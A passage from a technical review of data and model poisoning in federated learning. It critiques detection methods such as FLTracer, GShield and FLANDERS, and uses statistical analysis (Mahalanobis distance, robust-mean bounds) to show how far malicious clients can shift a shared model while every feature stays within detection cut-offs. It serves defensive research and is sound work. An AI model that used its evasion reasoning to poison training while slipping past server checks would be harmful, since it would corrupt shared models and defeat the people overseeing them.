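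The shared model's accuracy was 96.8% without an attack. When the malicious client poisoned 1% of its CIC records, accuracy was 96.4% if it altered the input feature and 4.3% if it flipped labels. Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that a server would easily notice the flipped labels but miss the altered feature.

However, detection here means only that accuracy falls. The server never compares the clients' updates, feature by feature or in any other way. An attack counts as successful and unnoticed if accuracy and the attack success rate both stay at least 40%. On UNSW, an attack that altered 20% of the records counted as unnoticed even though it lowered accuracy from 80% to 47%.

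The 1% result is also unrepresentative. The table shows accuracy on CIC at some of the ten poisoning rates.

| Records poisoned | One input feature altered | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.4% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 26.9% | 5.4% |
| 3% | 4.9% | 96.8% |
| 4% | 86.1% | 94.9% |
| 10% | below 35% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 74.3% | 12.8% |
| 25% | 96.8% | 92.0% |

Altering one input feature lowered accuracy below the threshold at six of the ten rates: 2%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 15%. By the study's definition, the server would have detected those attacks. On UNSW, accuracy fell below the threshold only at 4%. Flipping labels left accuracy on CIC above 90% at three of the ten rates.

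Accuracy jumps between 97% and 3% as poisoning increases, which suggests that something other than the attack affected the results. Flipping 1% of one client's labels falsifies about 0.5% of all training labels, which is very unlikely to make a two-class model wrong 96% of the time.

The reported training losses suggest an explanation, which is that the models had learned very little. A model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, and the clients' average losses all lie between 0.63 and 0.75. In the preprint's 33 tabulated attack results, accuracy is below 50% exactly when the average loss is above 0.693. The accuracies of 96.8% and 3.2% also add up to 100%, as they would if 96.8% of the test records belonged to one class and the model assigned every record to a single class, sometimes the common one and sometimes the rare one. If so, chance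 in training decided most of these results. The researchers drew the learning rate (the size of each training step) at random from a range spanning a factor of about 100, which would add to the variation.

The attack success rates are also hard to interpret. For the label-flipping attack, the researchers measured accuracy against reversed test labels, which is roughly one minus the ordinary accuracy. For the attack that alters a feature, the success rate is within 4 percentage points of accuracy in every tabulated result. If this rate also measures how often the model gives the correct label, a high value means that altering the feature barely affected the model's answers.

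### The journal version and its defence

In a 2025 journal version, Nowroozi and colleagues report results for ten clients, one of them malicious. The attack should be weaker because the malicious client holds a tenth of the data instead of half. Yet the server accuracies for the two original attacks match those in the preprint to almost every decimal place, which would be very unlikely in a new experiment. The journal version also leaves out the poisoning rates at which altering one feature made accuracy collapse.

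Nowroozi and colleagues add a third attack, VagueGAN, which replaces some of the malicious client's data with synthetic records. Accuracy fell to between 12% and 31%. They say the server can recognise this attack because it "impacts all features", while the other two change only one. This is the most direct statement of the claim among the federated learning experiments discussed here, but the evidence for it is again a fall in accuracy. The attacks aren't matched in size, and flipping labels changes no input feature. Altering one input feature can also shift a large part of a neural network's update, as the first section showed, so an attack on one column of the data may not be confined to one feature in the update the server receives.

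The proposed defence, random deep feature selection, trains the server's model on a random subset of 50 or 400 features. With 1% of the CIC records poisoned, the attack success rate was 96% without the defence, 34% with 50 features and 14% with 400. Accuracy was 90% with 50 features and 96% with 400. On UNSW, the attack success rate ranged from 19% to 30% with 50 features and from 14% to 19% with 400.

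In the reported results, randomly selecting 400 features protects better than selecting 50 at every poisoning rate. The opposite would be expected if the defence worked by leaving out the poisoned feature. A server that uses $s$ of $d$ features leaves out a single poisoned feature with probability $1-s/d$, so using fewer features should protect better against one-feature attacks, though an attack on every feature would always get through. If the success rates mean what they appear to mean, the defence must work in some other way. It also doesn't identify the malicious client, and the paper doesn't explain how a server that holds no training data would train on the selected features.

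### The missing experiment

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no federated experiment that varies the number of poisoned features while keeping the shift in each feature the same. A few recent papers cover parts of the question.

*FedGraph* (2026), a defence for language models that many clients fine-tune together, flagged a larger share of malicious clients as the poisoning rate rose. Over the same range, the attack success rate under plain averaging rose from 38% to 75%. The more damaging attacks were therefore easier to catch, which fits the F-Secure results on size.

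*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) measures breadth across directions instead of individual features. Its detector breaks part of each client's update, a matrix, into independent directions and measures how evenly the update's strength is spread over them. Poisoning that spreads over many directions makes the distribution more even and is easier to detect this way. Detecting poisoning concentrated in a few directions requires a second measure, the strongest directions' share of the total strength. Using both measures resembles pairing the sum rule with the max rule. But one direction can involve every coordinate of the matrix, so poisoning concentrated in a few directions could still be an all-feature attack.

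*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) poisons single input features in network traffic, and in one case two together. Packet rates needed considerably more poisoning than other features to achieve a similar effect. Clean models were often very sensitive to particular features, so high sensitivity alone didn't reveal which feature was poisoned. The poisoned feature stood out clearly only when the researchers compared the model with a baseline.

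## Can one-feature attacks be caught without flagging unusual honest clients?

A server can catch more one-feature attacks by lowering its cut-off, but it also flags more honest clients. Suppose 1,000 clients take part and one is malicious. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the server flags about 50 honest clients. Even if it always catches the malicious one, only about 2% of its flags (one in 51) are correct.

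A stricter cut-off removes most of these false alarms but misses more attacks. The table uses the max rule on 20 independent features, as in the earlier calculation, and an attack that shifts one feature by 4 times the spread among honest clients.

| False alarm rate | Cut-off in honest spreads | Honest clients flagged | Chance of flagging the attacker | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
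| 5% | 3.02 | 50 | 84% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.48 | 10 | 70% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 4.06 | 1 | 48% | 32% |

Even with the strictest cut-off, two flags in three are wrong, and the server misses the attacker about half the time.

False alarms do little harm if they hit different clients each round, because an honest client that misses one round in twenty still contributes nearly all its data. But if the server keeps flagging the same clients because their data is unusual, the shared model never learns from them.

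### Honest clients with unusual data

Heterogeneous data can make an honest client look exactly like a malicious one on some features. Early in training, a digit classifier may give each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. The gradient for each output unit's bias is the average of prediction minus label, so it is then about 0.1 minus that digit's share of the client's labels.

Suppose a malicious client holds equal numbers of all ten digits and labels its 1s as 7s. Then 20% of its labels are 7 and none are 1, so its gradient is −0.1 for the bias of 7, 0.1 for the bias of 1 and 0 for the other eight biases. An honest client that has no 1s and twice the usual number of 7s sends the same ten numbers, so no test on these ten features can separate the two clients. The gradients for the weights leading into the output units do differ, because they also depend on the images, and the malicious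 client trains the unit for 7 on images of 1s.

Several recent papers report that existing defences exclude honest clients whose updates are unusual. *KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) describes honest outliers as a frequent source of false alarms when clients hold different mixes of classes. Its defence instead compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones.

In *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026) aim to find unusual clients, whether or not they are malicious. Their server runs 128 sample inputs through the shared model and each client's trained model. Every unit in these networks is either on or off for a given input. For each pair of inputs, the server calculates the share of a layer's units in the same state for both. If 96 of a layer's 128 units match, the share is 0.75.

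The server then measures how much these shares differ between the client's model and the shared one. It combines the differences across layers into one number per client, giving later layers less weight when earlier ones already differ. From that number, it computes a median-based score similar to the one described earlier.

In the main test, one of ten clients had noisy, rotated or blurred images. That client's score stayed well above the others' on two combinations of network and dataset. But the client had followed the training procedure, so it was honest by the definition used here. A blurred camera lens could produce the same result. An operator might well want to know about the lens, but the score doesn't distinguish a faulty camera from an attack.

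The test also used only moderately heterogeneous data. In a separate experiment with no corrupted clients, Pérez-Corral and colleagues used much more uneven data, and some ordinary clients differed persistently from the rest. They report no detection or false alarm rates and leave attacks to future work.

### Features that vary together

The server can separate some attacks from honest variation by checking whether a client's features have their usual relationship to each other. If two features usually rise and fall together among honest clients, a client that is high on both may just have unusual data, but a client that is high on only one is more suspicious, even if neither value is extreme.

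Mahalanobis distance turns this idea into a score. Let $x$ be the list of a client's feature values and $m$ the list of honest means. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each feature and a measure of how each pair of features varies together. The squared distance is

$$D^2=(x-m)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-m).$$

For two features measured in honest spreads from their means, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

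$$D^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho=0$ it is the sum of the squared deviations, so the sum rule is a special case. The elliptic envelope in the F-Secure study flags clients whose Mahalanobis distance is too large. Its name comes from the boundary, which is an ellipse for two features.

If the correlation is 0.9 and honest values follow a bell curve, a 1% false alarm rate requires a cut-off of 9.2 for the squared Mahalanobis distance and about 12.7 for the plain sum of squares.

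| Client | Values | Sum of squares (cut-off 12.7) | Squared Mahalanobis distance (cut-off 9.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature attack | (2, 0) | 4 | 21.1 |
| All-feature attack | (2, 2) | 8 | 4.2 |
| All-feature attack in opposite directions | (2, −2) | 8 | 80 |
| Unusual honest client | (2.7, 2.7) | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The sum rule flags the unusual honest client and misses all three attacks. Mahalanobis distance does not flag the honest client, but it flags two of the attacks, including the one-feature attack. If each attack adds its shift to the ordinary variation in honest updates, the server flags the shift of (2, 0) about 95% of the time and the shift of (2, 2) about 22% of the time.

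The one-feature attack is easier to flag here because it breaks the usual relationship between the two features. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45 among honest clients, so a difference of 2 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. The shift of (2, 2) leaves the difference at zero and changes only the sum. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.95 among honest clients, so a sum of 4 is only about two standard deviations from the mean.

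This ordering depends on the correlation. The shift of (2, 0) scores $4/(1-\rho^2)$ and the shift of (2, 2) scores $8/(1+\rho)$, so the one-feature attack scores higher only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. The number of shifted features doesn't determine the ordering, since the shift of (2, −2) also changes both features but has the highest score in the table.

If an honest client's data changes one feature but not the feature that usually changes with it, Mahalanobis distance makes that client look more suspicious than a test of each feature alone would.

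### Too many parameters for too few clients

Mahalanobis distance requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix, and the server can't get one for all the coordinates of a large model. With $d$ features, the matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries. For the smaller digit network in the first section, with 199,210 parameters, that is nearly 20 billion entries.

A server that estimates the matrix from $n$ clients can measure variation in at most $n-1$ independent directions. If $d$ is larger than $n-1$, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With two clients and two features, for example, the server can measure how values vary along the line between the two clients, but not across it.

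A generalised inverse, which ignores the directions without variation, doesn't help. Let the rows of $X$ be the clients' updates after the server has subtracted their mean, and let it estimate $\Sigma$ as $X^{\mathsf T}X/n$. The clients' squared distances are then $n$ times the diagonal entries of

$$X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{+}X^{\mathsf T}=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T},$$

where $^+$ marks the generalised inverse and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The equality holds whenever the updates vary in all $n-1$ possible directions, as they almost always do in a large model. Each diagonal entry on the right is $1-1/n$, so every client has a squared distance of exactly $n-1$. In a round of 100 clients they all score 99, however extreme the malicious one is.

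Even with few features, no client can score above $n-1$ if the server estimates the mean and covariance from the same round. With ten clients the limit is 9, so none could pass the cut-off of 9.2 in the example. F-Secure avoided both problems by using 18,291 models from the previous week and 18 summary features, which have only 171 variances and covariances to estimate.

A summary can hide an attack by leaving out the information that would reveal it. For example, when two features have a correlation of 0.9, principal component analysis identifies their sum as the direction of greatest variation. If the server keeps only the sum, the shift of (2, 0) lies about 1 standard deviation from the mean and the shift of (2, 2) about 2. The server has discarded the difference between the features, which exposed the one-feature attack. A very large attack would still show up in the summary because it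 would itself become one of the main sources of variation.

The server can also analyse each layer separately, which keeps the relationships within a layer but loses those between layers. Even a single layer can have too many parameters. The final layer of AUROR's traffic-sign network has 2,795, so the server would need at least 2,796 clients just to make the layer's covariance matrix invertible, and many more to estimate it well.

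### FLTracer's four kinds of feature

FLTracer, from 2023, splits each update into four kinds of feature, each meant to expose certain attacks:

- The signs of all the coordinates expose a client that reverses its update.
- The ranks show where the client falls among all clients on each coordinate, and expose attacks that change many values.
- The parameters of the final layer expose false labels.
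- The earlier layers, which extract patterns from the input, expose backdoors.

The first three are still long lists, so the server uses principal component analysis to reduce each list to one number per client, then computes a median-based score. It flags a client if any score exceeds 2.5 estimated standard deviations.

The paper wrongly interprets a score above 2.5 as a 99.38% probability that the client is malicious. That figure is the share of a bell curve that lies below 2.5. The score ignores the sign of the deviation, so about 1.2% of honest clients would exceed 2.5 on each feature. With one malicious client among 1,000, checking a single feature would flag about 12 honest clients, so at most about 7% of its flags would be correct.

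The server checks the earlier layers in a more elaborate way. Image networks contain many small grids of weights, called kernels, often three by three. For each kernel, the server compresses each client's weights to two numbers and computes Mahalanobis distances between clients. Using only two numbers makes the covariance easy to estimate, but checking each kernel separately ignores how different kernels vary together.

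The server then compares each client's pattern of distances with the median pattern. Backdoored models tend to differ most in the deeper layers, but so do some honest models trained on very unusual data. Except in the most extreme cases, the server therefore flags a client only if its pattern has also changed abruptly since earlier rounds. A Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting the next state of a changing system, predicts the client's expected pattern.

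Most of the tests used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The table shows average detection rates, followed by average false alarm rates, on heterogeneous data.

| | Untargeted attacks | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 32%, 32% | 83%, 25% |
| DnC | 74%, 23% | 86%, 18% |
| FLAME | not tested | 48%, 29% |
| FLTracer | 95%, 3% | 99%, 2% |

Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates, DnC removes clients whose updates are extreme in the direction of greatest variation, and FLAME groups clients by the direction of their updates.

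The comparison puts Multi-Krum at a disadvantage because it had to reject two more clients than there were attackers. With one attacker in a round of ten clients, it had to flag at least two of the nine honest ones, a false alarm rate of 22%. But DnC and FLAME also flagged many honest clients.

FLTracer flagged more honest clients as the data became more uneven. Against one backdoor, it flagged none when all clients had similar data, about 2% when the data was moderately uneven, and 8% when each client had only one class. (The paper gives two rates for the middle setting, apparently because one table swaps the results for DnC and FLTracer.) Its detection rate fell from 100% to 94%.

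These results are good, but in most tests at least a tenth of the clients were malicious. With the overall average detection rate of 97% and false alarm rate of 2.7%, a server with one malicious client among 1,000 would flag about 27 honest ones.

Comparing clients with their own past cut the false alarm rate from 15% to 7% against one backdoor, but raised it from 0.8% to 2.3% against another. The comparison also assumes that a client's data stays the same or changes slowly. The server will therefore wrongly flag honest clients whose data changes suddenly, which the paper describes as an acceptable tradeoff. Newly installed software could cause such a change, and it caused several of the repeat flags in F-Secure's live trial.

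The tests include no attack on a single coordinate, so it is unclear how well the method would find one. The signs and ranks should be of little use because, like the count rule, they limit how much any coordinate can contribute. However far a client shifts one coordinate, it can change only one sign, and in a round of ten clients it can move at most nine places in one ranking. The final-layer parameters and the kernels keep the actual size of the change, so they are more likely to reveal the attack if the shift is large enough to remain detectable after compression.

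### One score for spread-out and concentrated changes

The detector in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* measures how a client's low-rank adapter update is spread across directions. Each client keeps its main model fixed during federated training and sends only a small correction to two of its layers. The correction to each layer is the product of two matrices, $BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ has only $r$ columns. The experiments used $r=8$.

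The server finds the strengths of the eight directions in $A$, known as singular values, and divides them by their total to get the shares $p_1,\dots,p_8$, from largest to smallest. The detector's two measures are then

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{8}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad R=p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4+p_5.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly strength is spread across the directions, and $R$ measures how concentrated it is. If all eight directions are equally strong, $H$ is 2.08 and $R$ is 0.63. If each direction is half as strong as the one before, except that the last two are equal, $H$ is 1.38 and $R$ is 0.97.

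The client's score combines its deviations from the round's averages:

$$S=\lambda\,\bigl|R-\bar R\bigr|+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{|H-\bar H|}{\sigma_H}.$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\bar H$ are the averages across clients, $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of $H$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the measures.

However, the formula divides only the second deviation by a standard deviation. In the paper's example, $R$ stays above 0.9 for every client plotted, so the first deviation is less than 0.1, while the second is often around 1. Even with $\lambda$ at 0.7, the first term adds less than 0.07 and the second typically adds about 0.3. The measure for concentrated attacks therefore has little influence on the score, and the two measures are less complementary than they appear. The entropy can still expose concentrated attacks, because it falls when the strength becomes more concentrated.

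Another problem is that the cut-off excludes a fixed share of clients each round, whether or not any are malicious. The server excludes clients whose scores exceed a percentile of that round's scores, and the paper gives the 95th as an example. With that setting and ten clients, the server excludes exactly one per round. Two of the ten clients in the tests were malicious, so it could catch at most one of them per round. With 1,000 clients and one attacker, it would exclude 50 clients, at least 49 of them honest.

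The paper reports only the accuracy of the finished models, so the detection and false alarm rates are unknown. The paper's method was the most accurate of nine in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and heterogeneity. On photographs sorted into ten classes, its average lead over the best competitor was 2.7 percentage points. Part of this gain comes from a separate step that gives more weight to clients whose updates agree with the overall training direction. In one test, removing that step lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 45.4%.

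The same test shows how much an unreliable feature can reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell to 37.6% when the server computed the score from $B$ instead of $A$. It was 39.8% when the server used both, still far below the result for $A$ alone. The paper attributes this to variation in $B$ among honest clients, which leads the server to exclude some of them.

### A learned profile of honest updates

GShield, from December 2025, builds its profile of honest updates before any attack begins. It works in two stages:

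1. During 5, 10 or 15 initial rounds, the server computes the cosine similarity of clients' last-layer gradients and uses k-means to split the clients into two groups. It treats the larger, denser group as honest and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarities.
2. In later rounds, it computes a similarity score $s$ for each client and excludes the client if $|s-\mu|/\sigma$ is too large.

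The paper calls this last quantity a Mahalanobis distance. With only one feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so it can't account for relationships between features as the two-feature example did.

The tests used 50 clients with heterogeneous data, and half of them took part in each round. The malicious clients labelled examples of one class as another. The table shows how often the finished model correctly recognised the attacked class when 25% of clients were malicious and there were five initial rounds.

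| Dataset | GShield | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, CIC-Darknet2020 | 77% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Network traffic, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 84% | 54% | 53% | 60% | 55% |
| Clothing images | 92% | 81% | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits | 98% | 87% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

GShield did best on all four datasets, by a very large margin on the first. With 15 initial rounds instead of five, recognition of the attacked class fell from 77% to 62% on the first dataset but rose from 84% to 91% on the second. The paper reports no detection or false alarm rates.

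The method depends on the initial rounds being free of attackers, and the experiments guaranteed this by adding malicious clients only after those rounds. This is a strong assumption, although the paper describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of adversaries. The other defences in the comparison don't learn a profile from an attack-free period.

The server builds the profile while every client is honest, but it leaves out the smaller or looser group, which puts unusual clients at a disadvantage from the start. If those clients keep sending similar updates, the server will probably exclude them later as well. The paper describes this as a benefit, on the grounds that such updates are low-quality. But if a client is the main source of examples of a rare class, excluding it could harm the shared model more than a weak attack would.

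A single similarity score can also hide a one-feature attack. Suppose a client changes one last-layer coordinate by a tenth of the gradient's length, at right angles to the original gradient. The cosine similarity between the old and new gradients is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995. In a layer with 2,795 parameters, this change is more than five times the typical size of a coordinate, so a test on that coordinate might well detect it. GShield's ability to detect it depends on whether honest clients' similarity scores vary by less than about 0.005.

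### What counts as one feature depends on the representation

An attack on one coordinate can become an attack on every feature if the server transforms the update first. The discrete cosine transform, which image compression also uses, rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For a list $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$, the strength of wave $u$ is

$$F_u=a_u\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}x_i\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2N},$$

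with $a_0=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $a_u=\sqrt{2/N}$ for the other waves. The first wave is flat, and later ones vary faster along the list. The table gives the change in each wave when an attack shifts one or all of four coordinates by 1.

| Shift in the coordinates | Shift in the wave strengths |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.50, 0.65, 0.50, 0.27) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

The one-feature attack now shifts all four features, and the all-feature attack shifts only one. The transform preserves the total size of the shift, which is 1 in the first row and 2 in the second.

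The transform changes which attacks the max rule can find. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the max rule flagged an all-feature attack of total size 6 only 5.2% of the time. If all the shifts have the same sign, the transform combines them into a single shift of 6, which the max rule flags about 93% of the time. But an attack on one coordinate now spreads over nearly all the waves and becomes as hard to find as the all-feature attack was before the transform. The sum rule gives the same result before and after the transform in this example. Mahalanobis distance doesn't change either, even when features are correlated, provided the server keeps all the waves and also transforms the covariance matrix.

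*FreqFed* (2023) applied frequency analysis to model updates to detect backdoors and untargeted attacks. *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Anusuya and Karthika Renuka, 2026) uses a more compact version. The server breaks each client's weights into waves of different frequencies and keeps only the five strongest. It then compares clients on those five features using three standard methods: k-means, a one-class support vector machine (which learns a boundary around normal points) and an isolation forest (which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest).

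The test had 11 clients with handwritten digits. All three methods found the malicious clients when there were two, but k-means missed some when there were three. The attacks were crude enough that a server with a few labelled digits could have found the malicious clients by testing each client's model. Their models were only 60% to 64% accurate, compared with more than 97% for the honest ones. Anusuya and Karthika Renuka also report a precision of 93% and a detection rate of 91%. The detection rate can't come from a single run with two or three attackers, and they don't explain how they averaged it.

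The method is poorly suited to catching a one-coordinate attack because it keeps only the strongest waves. In a layer with $M$ rows and $N$ columns of weights, a shift of 1 in one weight changes each wave by at most $2/\sqrt{MN}$. The first layer of the smaller digit network connects 784 pixels to 200 units, so the limit is about 0.005. Even a change large enough to stand out on its own coordinate will barely affect the five features the server keeps.

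## How much harm can poisoning do while every feature looks normal?

Every cut-off leaves room for some poisoning below it. In AUROR's tests, six of 30 clients escaped detection and still made the model misclassify about a third of all 5s. That is only one case, but a short calculation gives a limit for any test that flags clients by their distance from the honest clients' mean.

### How far the average can move

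Suppose a share $q$ of the clients is malicious, and the server accepts deviations on a feature of up to $z$ times the spread among honest clients. The malicious clients can then shift the feature's average by at most $qz$ times that spread. With 20 malicious clients among 100 and $z=1.5$, the largest possible shift is 0.3 times the spread.

The attack moves the average further than chance usually would. The mean of the 80 honest clients has a sampling error of $1/\sqrt{80}\approx 0.11$ spreads, and the shift is about 2.7 times that. The shift also fits the first term of Yin and colleagues' error bound, $q/\sqrt m$, since $1/\sqrt m$ is roughly one honest spread.

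If all $d$ features shift by 0.3 spreads, the average moves a straight-line distance of $0.3\sqrt d$. That is 1.3 spreads for 20 features and 134 for the smaller digit network, with its 199,210 parameters. The sampling error grows with $\sqrt d$ too, so the ratio stays at 2.7 in any one round. But sampling errors largely point in a new direction each round, while an attacker can keep pushing in the same one. Over 100 rounds, the pushes add up to 100 times their size and independent errors to only ten times theirs, which raises the ratio to 27. (If the same clients take part every time, some of their deviation is permanent and the ratio grows more slowly.)

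The table shows the farthest a malicious fifth of the clients could move the average under each rule, if the server knows the honest mean and spread. It replaces the example value of 1.5 with the limits from the earlier comparison, which are cut-offs of 3.02 and about 5.2 for the max rule and a total of about $\sqrt d$ spreads for the distance limit.

| Features | Sampling error, 80 honest clients | Max rule | Distance limit |
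|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 199,210 | 50 | 460 | 90 |

An attack on a single feature could move the average by only 0.6 spreads with 20 features and 1.0 with 199,210, far below the max rule's figures. Small changes across many features are therefore the hardest to detect with tests that check each feature separately, because no single value is extreme but the total grows with the size of the model. The distance limit allows a smaller total, but nearly all of it can fall on one coordinate, as El Mhamdi and colleagues warned.

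*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) reports that attackers can get past existing filters by making small changes across many parameters. A paper at the 2026 conference of AAAI, an association for AI research, reports that they can also do so by changing only a small part of the model.

### From shifted parameters to wrong answers

The distance a model moves is a poor predictor of how many answers it will get wrong. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the 2019 attack against plain averaging with up to two of 20 clients malicious. The attack reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 97.4% on handwritten digits and from 82.0% to 37.1% on small photographs. The photograph model was also larger and trained for ten times as many rounds, so the difference may not come from the task alone.

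One reason for such differences is that honest clients partly undo a shift. Suppose a parameter is a distance $w$ from its best value, and the model's error is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ higher as a result, where $\lambda$ measures how steeply the error rises. The honest gradient is $\lambda w$, which pulls the parameter back. If poisoning adds a constant push $b$, the parameter drifts until push and pull cancel at $w=b/\lambda$, and the error has then risen by

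$$\frac{b^2}{2\lambda}.$$

With $b=0.01$, the rise is 0.0005 if $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.05 if $\lambda=0.001$. The same push is equally hard to detect in both cases, but it does a hundred times as much damage to the parameter with the smaller $\lambda$, although that damage takes about a hundred times as long to build up.

A higher error doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99, that probability can fall a long way before another digit overtakes it, but a small shift is enough when the two leading classes are at 0.40 and 0.35. A server therefore can't calculate a bound on wrong answers from a bound on the shift without testing the model.

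### What no test can tell apart

If malicious updates follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones, any detector flags the same share of both. Its detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate.

The detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the greatest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) shows that this distance is at most $\Delta/\sqrt2$ for bell curves that differ only in their means, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the means in honest spreads. For a total shift of 0.1 spreads, a server with a false alarm rate of 5% can therefore detect at most 12% of malicious clients, whatever test it uses.

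Malicious updates drawn at random from the honest distribution would do no more harm than honest ones. Malicious updates do harm by favouring one side of the honest range. Checking the whole group of clients might reveal this bias even when no individual client stands out, but group checks also have a limit.

Consider a single feature and a malicious share of 20%. In one case, the honest mean is −0.32 spreads and the malicious values lie towards the upper end. In the other, the honest mean is +0.32 and the malicious values lie towards the lower end. The malicious fifth can make the combined distribution identical in the two cases. A server that sees only the values can't know which case it is in, so any estimate it makes of the honest mean is off by at least 0.32 spreads in one of them. Adding more clients doesn't help. The distance $\delta$ at which the two cases become indistinguishable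 solves

$$2\Phi(\delta)-1=\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $\Phi(\delta)$ is the probability that a bell-curve value lies below $\delta$. For a malicious share of 10%, $\delta$ is 0.14.

The ordinary median reaches this limit. If 20% of the values are extremely high, 62.5% of the honest values lie below the overall median, which is 0.32 spreads above the honest mean. For one feature and a very large round, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

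### The extra price of checking coordinates separately

The median loses this advantage when there are many features. The two-case argument depends only on the total distance between the two honest means, so the unavoidable error is still 0.32 spreads in total, even for thousands of features. But the coordinate-wise median can be off by 0.32 spreads on every coordinate at once, for a total error of $0.32\sqrt d$ spreads across $d$ features. This is 1.4 spreads for 20 features and 142 for the digit network.

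Diakonikolas and colleagues put the general size of this error at about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of the data that an attacker controls. Discarding the obvious outliers before averaging can still leave an error of that order, as the distance limit did in the table above. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, can also be off by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

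One of the two methods that Diakonikolas and colleagues propose looks for the direction in which the data varies most:

1. Compute how much the updates vary in every direction and find the direction with the greatest excess over what honest data would show.
2. If the excess is small, return the average.
3. If it is large, remove the updates that lie far out in that direction and start again.

The method works because a small group can move the average a long way only if its members lie far out in a shared direction, which increases the variance along that direction. In the earlier attack, a fifth of the clients shift each of 20 features by 1.5 spreads. This raises the variance of any single feature from 1 to $1+0.2\cdot0.8\cdot1.5^2=1.36$, but the variance along the direction of the whole shift, which is 6.7 spreads long, rises to 8.2.

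The attacker can avoid this increase only by making the shift smaller. If the server tolerated a variance of 2 in any direction, a malicious fifth of the clients whose values otherwise varied like honest ones could move the average by at most 0.5 spreads in total, whether there were 20 features or 200,000.

For bell-shaped data, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the error stays nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the number of features, $d$. Lai, Rao and Vempala worked on the problem at the same time and covered a wider range of distributions. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, Lai, Rao and Vempala's error for the mean grows with $\sqrt{\log d}$ when the covariance is unknown. For the digit network, $\sqrt{\log d}$ is about 3.5, while $\sqrt d$ is 446.

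These guarantees need a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires about $d/\varepsilon^2$ updates if the covariance of honest updates is known and $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ if it isn't. With a malicious share of 20%, the digit network would need about 5 million clients with known covariance and a trillion without it. The 18 summary features in the F-Secure study would need only about 450 and 8,100, both fewer than the number of models F-Secure had. So the theory is much better suited to a few well-chosen features than to a full update.

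Heterogeneous data is another obstacle, because honest clients then also vary widely in some directions, and the method may remove some of these clients. A follow-up by the same group, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), weakened the assumptions about the data and tested the approach on real datasets. DnC applies the idea to federated learning, but it flagged many honest clients in the previous section's comparison with FLTracer.

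### Forecasting each client's next update

The server can also use past rounds to narrow what counts as normal, by comparing each client's update with that client's own history. Suppose each client's updates vary around their usual course only a third as much as updates vary between clients. If the server allows deviations of up to 1.5 spreads, using the client's own spread lowers the limit from 1.5 to 0.5 between-client spreads. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, they can then move the average by 0.1 between-client spreads instead of 0.3.

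FLANDERS, a filter that Gabrielli and colleagues built for rounds with a malicious majority, assumes that honest training follows a regular course and that poisoned updates are harder to predict. To check this, the researchers followed one honest and one malicious client over 50 rounds of training on digits and measured how much information each client's model in one round contained about its model in the next. The honest client was more predictable than the malicious one under all four attacks tested, though one client of each kind is a small sample.

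In every round, the server arranges the clients' models in a table $\Theta_t$, with one column per client and one row per parameter. It forecasts the next table from the last:

$$\hat\Theta_t=A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B.$$

The matrix $A$ mixes parameters and $B$ mixes clients, so the forecast for one client can draw on all the others. The procedure is:

1. Fit $A$ and $B$ to recent rounds. The server holds one matrix fixed while it solves for the other, then swaps them, and repeats this up to 100 times.
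2. Score each client by the distance between the model it sent and the forecast. A client with no recent history gets its distance from the current shared model instead.
3. Keep the $k$ clients with the lowest scores and combine their models by averaging or any other rule.
4. In the stored history, replace each discarded model with the client's previous one or with the shared model, so that suspected poison doesn't distort the next forecast.

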